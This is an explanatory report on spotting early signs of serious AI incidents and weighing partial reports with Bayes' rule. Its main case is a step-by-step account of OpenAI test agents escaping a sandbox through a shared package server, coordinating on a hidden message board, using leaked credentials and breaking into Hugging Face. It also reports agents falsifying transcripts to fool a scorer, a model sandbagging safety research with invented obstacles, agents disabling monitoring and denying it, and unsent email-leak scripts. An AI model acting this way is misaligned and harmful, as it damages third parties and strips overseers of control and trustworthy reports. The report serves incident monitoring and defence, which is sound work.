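# Early-warning signs of serious AI incidents and how to weigh partial, conflicting reports

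## What counts as a warning, and who is watching

Early warning in AI safety, as in aviation or public health, means noticing small events that tend to come before large failures, judging how much they mean, and telling someone who can act. These events are often mundane, such as an unexpected alert or an email from an uneasy engineer, and most of them lead nowhere. The methods come largely from safety engineering, which has long collected reports of near misses, and from intelligence work, where analysts list in advance the signs that an attack may be coming. These methods matter more for AI now that companies run models as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps, executing code and using the internet. Unlike most chatbot mistakes, an agent's mistakes can directly affect other people's computers.

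In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, reported a further batch on 16 September, the earliest from October 2025. OpenAI disclosed four more a month later and rated two of them "critical", although it had not found or disclosed those two until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that this number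 came from OpenAI's own reports to the state and does not mean 80 cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the claims. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed four incidents between July and September. Across the industry, the Loss of Control Observatory, a project with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counted over 300 reports in July of AI systems escaping control, lying or ignoring instructions, nearly double June's figure, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* cites a Centre for Long-Term Resilience figure of 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total, which may well be the same tally. There are also reports of deliberate misuse. In November the FBI warned of an AI hacking tool, and eleven days later news broke of an intrusion into a system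 that the CIA used. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) cites reports that the two are connected, which investigators have not publicly confirmed.

### The terms, and the dispute over near misses

A serious incident is an event in which an AI system causes or directly contributes to grave harm or a major breach of security or control. A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but did not. A precursor is an event that completes part of a chain of failures that can lead to a serious incident, whether or not the rest follows.

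Near misses and precursors overlap. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, after a reset of its context (the text it was working from), had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, Hindustan Times reports. This was a near miss because running them could have leaked private mail, and a precursor because the agent had already prepared the leak.

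Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cover the same ground with a life cycle. It begins with a hazard, which is a flaw in the system itself. Exposure to an outside environment turns the hazard into a situation, which can produce either a near miss or a harm event. In the email case, the hazard was probably some disposition left over from training. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that it came from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

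Wei and Heim count both near misses and harm events as "incidents", but note that as of July 2025 there was no consensus definition. A year later, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions in use and found that they still differed, mainly over whether to include events that could have caused harm but didn't.

| Who defines it | Term | Does unrealised harm count? |
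|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (public archive) | AI incident | Yes, as a "near harm event" |
| AIAAIC Repository (public archive) | AI incident | Yes, once the event is public |
| OECD (intergovernmental body) | AI incident | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | No |
| California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, which adopts its definition | Critical safety incident | In one case: a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially raises catastrophic risk |

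The OECD classifies possible harm separately, as a "hazard", and two entries in its public monitor show the difference. Developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission, and OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is based on that actual damage. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) is instead based on the argument that losing a team responsible for watching catastrophic risks plausibly makes future harm more likely, even though no AI system had done anything new.

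The definitions in the table give different results for the unsent email scripts. The AI Incident Database's wording plausibly covers them, but the OECD's definition of an incident and the EU's definition of a serious incident do not. In California, the answer would depend on whether the agent was deceiving its developer and whether catastrophic risk increased, and both look doubtful on the reported facts.

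Much of this disagreement arises because the definitions serve different purposes. Legislators who attach duties and penalties to a term want it to be precise, and "could have caused harm" is hard to delimit. Sidhu and colleagues add that wider mandatory reporting means more work for those who file reports and those who must read them. A monitor (any person, organisation or automated system whose job is to notice signs of a coming failure) needs a broader definition, because one that requires harm to have occurred gives no warning of it. Older high-risk industries formally track near misses to detect trouble, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Even with an agreed definition, it would remain unsettled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, so totals like "80" or "300" need the counting rule stated beside them.

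In intelligence practice, an indicator is something a monitor decides in advance to watch for, and an indication is an actual observation of it. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has applied this "indications and warning" method to loss of control of AI, with five levels of severity, as IST's *Q&A* explains. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put three incidents from the summer at Level 2. A reasonable indicator would be "agents pass messages between environments that should be separate". Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI's September disclosures included an indication of this, in which models had used one of the company's internal software repositories as a message board.

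A monitor can raise a false alarm, warning of something that isn't happening, or it can miss something that is. Making a given monitor more sensitive reduces misses but produces more false alarms, all of which someone has to read.

### Who can see what

The developer is closest to the model. Its security team watches networks and accounts. Its alignment team, which studies whether models behave as intended, can also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual layers of automated detection: fast filters screen each exchange as it happens, slower classifiers examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs check for failures the real-time tools may have missed.

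This monitoring has gaps, and some of them are growing. OpenAI's own evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought can reveal about misbehaviour, according to Fortune (2026). Astra also underperformed on safety research, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI's researchers noticed this, but the company's automated monitors had not flagged it as misalignment. In a follow-up experiment, Astra completed about 10 per cent of hidden checklist items when the task looked like safety research and about 16 per cent when a matched task looked like ordinary capabilities work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the results at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti AI disattivano i controlli* reports that one agent removed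 monitoring from a user's code and then denied it, and that another blocked automatic alerts bound for the safety team. People still detect many incidents even where automation is mature. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

An organisation under attack has the traces an intruder leaves on its machines, but not the task, training or reasoning behind them. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes an interview in which Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the July attack felt "very weird and unprecedented". OpenAI had the records of what the agents had been asked to do.

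Outside evaluators fall between the two. Under agreements that OpenAI announced in November, four organisations get access to internal material that can include unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each one does. Apollo Research gets flagged behaviours and records of interventions, and examines whether a model could secretly work against its developer without the safeguards catching it. METR examines alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Transluce looks for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This is far more access than outsiders usually get, but OpenAI still chooses the evaluators and what they can see.

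Testing has limits, whoever does it. OpenAI acknowledged in December that fixed tests cover only known risks and that models can recognise a test and adjust to it, according to a Russian-language summary, RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). Adversarial audits find failures but don't show how common they are in real use.

Public incident databases cover only incidents that have already come to light. The OECD's monitor draws on press reports, and the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also accept submissions from the public. Regulators learn what companies are required to tell them, what companies volunteer, and what they hand over under subpoena. California's attorney general got the figure of 80 from OpenAI. Journalists have sources inside companies, which the others mostly lack, but they can seldom check what those sources say against the logs.

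Evidence of an incident can be split among several parties, as it was with DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had taken about 20 edits in the previous decade. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts there by OpenAI's agents. They rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers therefore had the agents' messages, but not the internal records of the runs that produced them. OpenAI was in a position to examine those runs, and the day after the report came out it acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Gizmodo reports that two anonymous Reuters sources claimed the company had known for weeks; OpenAI denied a separate claim that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.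 Regulators may have had no right to be told. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. Determining whether the posts were clutter or coordination required both the wiki's history and OpenAI's records, and judging from public reports, no one outside the company had both.

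In the US database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent that other people had also filed. Wei and Heim cite this finding in the longer version of their paper (2025) as a reason to collect reports from many kinds of witness.

### How far one report should move a belief

A monitor who holds one fragment needs a rule for how much to change their mind. Bayes' rule supplies it, and it is easiest to use in the form of odds:

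posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability that the monitor gives a hypothesis before considering the new report. Expressed as odds, it is the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The posterior is the probability that the monitor should give the hypothesis after considering the report.

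Suppose a monitor's prior probability that agents under test have escaped their sandbox this week is 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. An alert then arrives that is 50 times more likely if the agents have escaped than if they have not. Multiplying the prior odds by 50 gives odds of 50 to 999. Dividing 50 by the sum of 50 and 999 converts these odds to a probability of about 4.8 per cent.

Many people find this surprisingly low, but counting cases helps explain it. Imagine 100,000 such weeks. The agents have escaped in 100 of them, and the alert goes off in half of those, giving 50 correct warnings and 50 misses. In the other 99,900 weeks nothing is wrong, but the alert still goes off 1 per cent of the time, giving 999 false alarms. Of the 1,049 alerts, 50 are real. An alert is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of an escape by 50, but about 20 in 21 alerts are still false because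 escapes are so rare.

With the same detector, a week without alerts is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Such a week is about half as likely when agents are out as when they are not, so it lowers the odds that agents are out from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000. A company's report that its monitors flagged nothing can be similarly weak evidence.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. Someone who starts from 1 in 100 and sees the same alert ends at about 34 per cent, so two competent people can read a report the same way and still disagree about what is happening. The disclosures of 2026 are a reason to start higher than before, but we can't tell from them how much higher. Calculating a base rate, the frequency of an event in the population being watched, requires knowing the size of that population. Eighty losses of control would be a far higher rate in a thousand test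 runs than in ten million.

A report that is probably false can still be worth acting on. A 4.8 per cent chance that agents are loose on another company's servers easily justifies spending an hour checking the logs, and very likely justifies pausing the test, since both cause little disruption compared with the harm they might prevent. But it would be weak grounds for accusing anyone in public.

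## What was seen before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have published accounts of the July break-in, timed in places to the minute, so we can examine who saw what beforehand. OpenAI's staff came across parts of the problem three times in the seven weeks before the break-in (in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July), but the hacking tests still went ahead.

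OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, many of which have no internet access. The agents still have to install software, so at the time OpenAI let them fetch it from a server it hosted, which ran the commercial package manager Artifactory and could reach the internet. Many unrelated runs used the same login. The server therefore linked agents to one another and to the outside world, although OpenAI meant to isolate them from both.

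The July tests used ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a known flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and never intended to release. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had turned off its usual cyber safeguards for both models to measure their full ability.

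### Notes on a shared server, April to June

The earliest trace is a file that an agent wrote to Artifactory on 20 April, according to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 8 May an agent in a training run was given a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online documents the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get Artifactory to fetch the documents, failed, and left a stray file on the server. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a different file, reasoned that some other agent might have it and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 13 May other agents had found notes like this and started adding their own. They used the login OpenAI had given them, so they did not need to hack anything at this stage.

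OpenAI does not report that anyone noticed the note at the time. A person who read it would probably not have predicted an attack, since it asked for a missing file, and even the agent that wrote it had judged in its chain of thought that the idea was unlikely to work. But in mid-May, someone could have discovered that agents that were supposed to be separate had a way to communicate, and that one of them had tried to get out through the package server, which is where the July agents got out.

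By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory, partly by using tips from the message board. The same evening other agents, which had permitted web access, found six Hugging Face login tokens that their owners had accidentally exposed. They used the tokens to create a repository on the site and then to set up a small relay there for their own web traffic. This activity came from unrelated research, and OpenAI has no evidence connecting it to the July intrusion. It was still a very close precursor, because agents were using strangers' credentials to act on Hugging Face more than six weeks before the break-in.

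Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of internet access that OpenAI had disallowed. This is the first sighting by a person in the company's chronology. In its August accounts, OpenAI did not identify the team or say how the team interpreted the sighting or responded to it.

OpenAI later reviewed the chains of thought from one of the training runs that produced the research model. It found that the model probed systems outside the task more often as training went on, and that some of this probing earned reward, which reinforces the behaviour. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Someone tracking only the overall rate might have been reassured. Nobody had these measurements in June, because OpenAI made them with detection methods it improved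 after the incident.

### The June alert and the July outage

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created accounts for themselves. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic check of which services on a network will accept a connection. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and worked out that its agents were using Artifactory both as an improvised message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

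OpenAI has not given the responders' reasons. A plausible guess is that they expected traffic that looked like hacking, because ExploitGym is a hacking test. A port sweep would be fairly common in such a test even if nothing were wrong, so it has a low likelihood ratio under Bayes' rule and is weak evidence of an incident. The message board is harder to explain this way, because nothing in the test required agents to talk to each other. The responders also seem to have decided without knowing the most serious fact, the administrator takeover the day before. According to OpenAI's chronology, staff discovered it only on 5 July. Whether the responders should have stopped the run given what they knew depends on how likely it was that something was wrong, and on how much harm would come from stopping needlessly or failing to stop.

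The agents carried on, and by 29 June they could run their own commands on the server. Late on 4 July, the volume of their activity took Artifactory down. The next day, responders trying to restore it found accounts, repositories and add-ons that no employee had authorised. The responders took the server offline that day, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route that had led to administrator rights. On 6 July they reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory.

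This was a quick and fairly thorough response to a vulnerable server. But the leaders in charge of it on 5 July did not know that the message board existed, or did not grasp what it meant that the agents were communicating. The on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in its blog post of the same day it wrote "should have".

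Rebuilding the server wiped the message board but could not change the research model, which had been in training during the weeks when the board and the improvised internet access were available. Agents running on that model later recreated both. This would have been hard to foresee on 5 July. One small clue came the next day, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, less than twelve hours after it came online. OpenAI does not attribute these attempts to anyone, but agents seem the most likely source.

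### The restart and the break-in

OpenAI approved the restart of its cyber evaluations on 7 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that researchers then launched several large ExploitGym experiments, with at least tens of thousands of agents. The earliest runs METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC that day. Agents were back on the public internet roughly three hours later.

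OpenAI's chronology lists no alerts between the restart and 19 July. The times below come from OpenAI's technical report, and the right-hand column is an inference from where each action took place.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did | Who would have held traces |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the public internet through the rebuilt server | OpenAI |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Started a new message board, hidden in folder names | OpenAI |
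| 9 July, 08:30 | Ran code in a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud provider | OpenAI, Modal's customer |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials found in a public dataset | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Got a Hugging Face server to return confidential data | OpenAI, Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran a first command on a Hugging Face server | OpenAI, Hugging Face |
| 12 July, 22:59 | Joined Hugging Face's private network | OpenAI, Hugging Face |
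| 13 July, 00:50 | Downloaded private source code | OpenAI, Hugging Face |

For the first three days, then, OpenAI was almost the only party that could have noticed. One of its controls worked for a while. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to reach the internet. The network blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead. OpenAI could have seen this near miss immediately, but it does not mention any alert from the blocked connection.

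The message board was also conspicuous. The part of Artifactory that housed it contained about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR found that about 1.2 million of these made up the agents' messages and shared files. On a first inspection, fewer than 5 per cent of the rest looked like legitimate use of the server. The total would have been smaller on 9 July, but an ordinary check on what was filling up the server might still have revealed the board, without anyone reading the agents' reasoning.

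Once the agents were running commands at Hugging Face, they went from one worker machine to administrator-level access across several server clusters in under 13 hours. They eventually ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and copied four private code repositories.

### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face may have encountered the attack a day early without any reason to recognize it. METR reports that on 10 July the site blocked some agents that were trying to open accounts and request datasets, treating them as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. Such a site presumably blocks bots all the time.

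Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a system in which language models separate real signals from daily noise in security data. The correlation between several signals exposed the compromise. To see why combining signals helps, suppose that three signals are each five times more likely during an intrusion than on an ordinary day, and that the prior odds of an intrusion are 1 to 999. Any one signal raises the probability to only about 0.5 per cent. All three together multiply the odds by 125 and raise the probability to about 11 per cent, provided that they don't share an innocent cause, such as a software update that sets off all of them.

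Hugging Face seems to have been better at recognising the intrusion than at recognising how urgent it was. Its disclosure gave neither the time of the first alert nor the severity assigned to it. But one of the repairs it listed was to improve alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That suggests the alert did not get anyone's attention so quickly in July, when the attackers were moving through the company's systems over a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts from the longer reconstruction that Hugging Face released on 27 July, and about two-thirds of the recovered actions fall on the Saturday and Sunday.

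The last action that Hugging Face recovered took place on Monday 13 July, about 46 hours after the first command on one of its servers. The company locked the agents out that day. The attack had already shrunk by then, partly by luck. At around 01:30 UTC on Sunday, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was.

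Hugging Face watched events for a shorter time than the later reconstruction suggests. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's figure of about 17,600 recovered actions, starting early on 9 July. Hugging Face recovered these from the agents' own logs, on an outside sandbox the agents had been using, and then matched them with its platform records. The 9 July actions mostly concern the agents' escape and their preparations elsewhere, which Hugging Face could not have seen at the time.

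By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that autonomous agents had carried out the attack from start to finish, working from many short-lived sandboxes. It thought their software resembled a framework for security research. It did not know which model the agents used, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open-weight model without any. It did not mention that a developer might have been testing its own model. In hindsight, the resemblance to a security research framework was the best clue to this in Hugging Face's account, although criminals can use the same frameworks.

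### Two investigations of one event

The next day, while ExploitGym was still running, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

Less than two weeks before Hugging Face described a swarm of agents with security-research tooling and no known owner, OpenAI's responders had found that agents in a hacking test had taken over one of the company's servers. Someone who knew both facts had good reason to ask whether the agents were OpenAI's, and searching the company's outbound traffic for connections to Hugging Face would have been a simple first step. But OpenAI's account doesn't show that the people who made contact on 17 July knew about the 5 July findings, and an outside criminal was also a reasonable first guess.

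The alert that did lead to an answer came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and the alert had nothing to do with Hugging Face. While staff investigated, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of an underlying machine. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

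On 20 July the responders went through files that the agents had stashed in an account on an outside storage service. They found Hugging Face credentials there and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, cites a talk OpenAI gave in August and says the company learned that it was responsible by making this request.

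A replaced credential is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Hugging Face had begun replacing secrets as a precaution, including some that may not have been stolen. OpenAI wrote only that the match made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The case became much stronger when Hugging Face reported that its investigators had come across both the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the storage account where OpenAI had found the credentials. OpenAI has not said when Hugging Face first saw that network name or whether anyone there had recognised it. If someone had, Hugging Face might have made the link itself, several days sooner.

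OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, ten days after its agents first got confidential data out of a Hugging Face server.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at the company over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the raw chains of thought.

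About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted nearly 1,200 messages. The attack also grew quickly. After one agent showed that files could be extracted from a Hugging Face server, the share of the board's active agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. A monitor would have had only hours to catch the attack while few agents were involved.

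The agents were trying to cheat on their test. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and took it to mean that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Instead, hundreds of agents tried to deceive the scorer they expected. They built easier copies of the programs they were supposed to attack and looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and a small share of them did falsify parts. They also looked for records of other test runs that might reveal how the scoring worked, which led them to Hugging Face.

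METR also documented considerable organisation among the agents. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the other agents. Agents adopted conventions for pausing or vetoing each other's work, and by 13 July some were signing messages cryptographically, after one had accidentally impersonated another. The coordination often broke down. OpenAI quotes several agents that read the board, called the activity hacking or unethical, and declined to join. Others objected on the board to particular tactics, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI does not describe any agent alerting a human.

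OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and some of those are probably impossible. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The company had the record of failures before July. It also had two cases from May, the spreadsheet and the missing file, in which an agent with an impossible task had turned to Artifactory to look for a way around it. Connecting the failures with these cases could have been useful before the event, but no one had done so.

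METR's evidence is strong on what the agents did from 7 to 13 July. The investigators traced a random sample of messages back to their authors, and estimate that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of activity on the board. The main weakness is that people read only a small part of this material. Most transcripts were far too long, so the investigators gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors, including inventing differences between two datasets, and worried that its summaries were too charitable to the agents. They found no sign that it had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

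OpenAI also chose the inquiry's dates, supplied the data and could redact non-public information, although METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used around $400,000 in free computing credits. It acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

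The most important limit on the evidence about early warning is that the investigators looked at almost nothing from before 7 July. They saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt, dated 26 June, in which an agent discovers an earlier message board. OpenAI's handling of alerts was outside their remit, so the account of who at OpenAI saw what in May, June and early July comes only from OpenAI. Much of that account is embarrassing to the company, which is a reason to believe what it includes, but doesn't help readers assess what it leaves out, such as the reasoning behind the advice of 27 June.

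### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring system had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company already had such monitors on many of its major training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

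The claim is plausible, though limited. To precede the first disclosure of confidential data, the alert would have had to go out before 04:38 UTC on 10 July. By then agents had been reaching the internet for two days and had broken into a workspace at another company. They also wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Another later described itself as attacking a third party with a leaked token and noted that this was arguably unauthorised. A monitor would not need to be very sensitive to detect remarks like these.

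OpenAI has not shown how often the system would also have paged someone when nothing was wrong. Neither the technical report nor the blog post gives a false-alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that flagged every run would catch every real case and still be useless. In reviewing past runs, the company used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitor's recall, the share of real cases that it flags, but it does not make clear how much of that improvement went into the system now in use. Either way, testing a monitor on the incident that taught its designers what to look for is a bit like grading a student on questions they have already seen. METR did not test the claim, because the effectiveness of safeguards was out of scope.

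That rate matters at OpenAI's scale. The company says it reviewed millions of runs after the incident. Over a million harmless runs, a monitor that wrongly paged someone once in 10,000 runs would produce 100 false alarms, and one that did so once in 1,000 would produce 1,000. Staff could probably investigate 100 false alarms properly, but with 1,000 they might start dismissing alerts, particularly now that OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a severe alert within half an hour.

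OpenAI could answer some of this from records it already has. The message boards first appeared in training runs in May. The company was monitoring many of its training runs by then, but it has not said whether it was monitoring those. If it was, it would be useful to know whether its monitors at the time missed the boards or flagged them to no effect.

Even a perfect detector would only have got someone's attention, and the port-sweep alert had already done that on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. The people who followed up the alert had found the message board.

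## Choosing which precursors to watch

OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board on 27 June, but nothing in the company's account suggests that anyone had decided beforehand how to interpret such a discovery. Intelligence services try to decide this in advance by writing down what an attack would require and what each preparation would look like from outside.

### Working back from the feared event

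US intelligence agencies began compiling lists of indicators around 1948 to get warning of a Soviet attack. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) describes how they did it. Grabo had specialised in warning since 1949 and wrote the original version as a classified textbook in the early 1970s.

The analyst starts from the event, such as an invasion, and asks what a country must do first. At a minimum, it has to supply its forces, move or alert them, and give the order to attack. The analyst then breaks each step into observable actions, so a heading like "mobilisation" may become a dozen or more items. The general steps come from logic and history, and details come from the adversary's military doctrine. A record of what the adversary did in a real crisis is especially valuable. For example, analysts refined some items on their lists after the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

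The July break-in is that kind of record for AI. Suppose the feared event is that agents under test break into another organisation's computers. Working back from it, with July as a guide, gives a list something like this:

| What the agents need | What it would leave visible | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A way out of the sandbox | Traffic to unexpected addresses through a server meant for installing software | A badly configured installation |
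| More control over that server | Accounts or administrator rights that no employee authorised | A colleague's undocumented change |
| A way to share what they learn | Messages among files that should all be software | Leftover logs |
| Someone else's credentials | Use of a login that the test did not supply | A login included in the task's data by mistake |
| Access to the target | Repeated connections to one company from a run that doesn't need it | An ordinary download |

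Future agents may take another route, and no list covers every case. Grabo warned that even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a list, and that collectors will see a smaller fraction still. She would keep an item even if it would probably go unseen, because someone might see it by luck. She also insisted that ticking off items has never produced a warning by itself. Much of the benefit comes from writing the list, because it makes people with detailed technical knowledge talk to people who understand warning. At an AI developer, the staff who run the servers and the staff who study model behaviour could write it together.

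Agencies once sorted their indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range signs, but mostly gave this up because real preparations don't keep to a schedule. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August had been waiting near the border since May, while Soviet preparations against Hungary in 1956 took only a few days. The timing also varied with OpenAI's agents. In the spring, up to 18 days passed between an agent's first known attempt to fetch documents through the package server and agents reaching the internet that way. After the July restart, it took about three hours.

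Grabo thought the most useful tool was a good chronology, which lists each event by the date it happened, not the date someone reported it. OpenAI's staff learned on 5 July that agents had gained administrator rights over the package server on 26 June. A chronology puts that event directly above the port sweep of 27 June and the message board that responders found while tracing the sweep, so all three look like parts of one operation. If the analyst filed them by date of discovery, they would look like two separate problems eight days apart.

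### Signs that fit the harmless explanation just as well

A sign belongs on the watch list only if it is more likely to appear when a serious incident is developing than when none is. In Bayesian terms, its likelihood ratio must be above 1, preferably far above.

Suppose that 90 per cent of agents on a hacking test scan the network when they are about to break out, and 90 per cent also scan it when they are only doing the test. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, so a scan does not change the odds of a breakout. Investigators looking back from a breakout could easily mistake the scan for a warning sign, because they would nearly always find one beforehand.

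Suppose that agents create an administrator account in 5 per cent of the runs that are heading for a breakout, and in 0.01 per cent of the runs that aren't. This indicator would miss 95 per cent of breakouts, but its likelihood ratio is 500. If a monitor initially put the probability of a breakout at 0.1 per cent, one sighting would raise it to about 33 per cent. A good list needs several indicators of this kind, because any one of them will miss most breakouts.

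Whether an action is useful as a warning sign can also depend on the setting. A network scan means little in a hacking test, but it would be strange from an agent assigned to fill in a spreadsheet.

Grabo wanted analysts to compare each piece of evidence with every competing hypothesis, including peace. She gave extra weight to expensive preparations, such as calling up half a million reservists, because a government that is only bluffing has cheaper ways to do it. Expense is a poor guide with AI agents because they spend their developer's computing power rather than their own resources. Whether an action helps with the assigned task is probably a better test. By that test, the message board was a much better indicator than the port sweep.

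She also warned against settling for the most reassuring explanation. An analyst should keep an odd report on file until it has a really satisfactory explanation, though a single report would rarely justify alerting anyone. Even careful analysis can point to the wrong event. Before East Germany closed the border inside Berlin in August 1961, Western analysts had studied the available signs closely, but these suggested the milder step of cutting off access to Berlin from the rest of East Germany.

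### The loss-of-control framework

The think tank IST published its version of the method for AI in February 2026, before the summer's incidents. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, proposed seven indicators:

- Scheming: covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the intended one while appearing to comply.
- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight, or coordinating with other AI systems to escape controls.
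- Deception: systematically creating false beliefs in people.
- Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions or data beyond what the system is allowed.
- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a goal that gave good results in training but is not the intended one.
- Model and behaviour drift: gradually losing safe behaviour over time in use.

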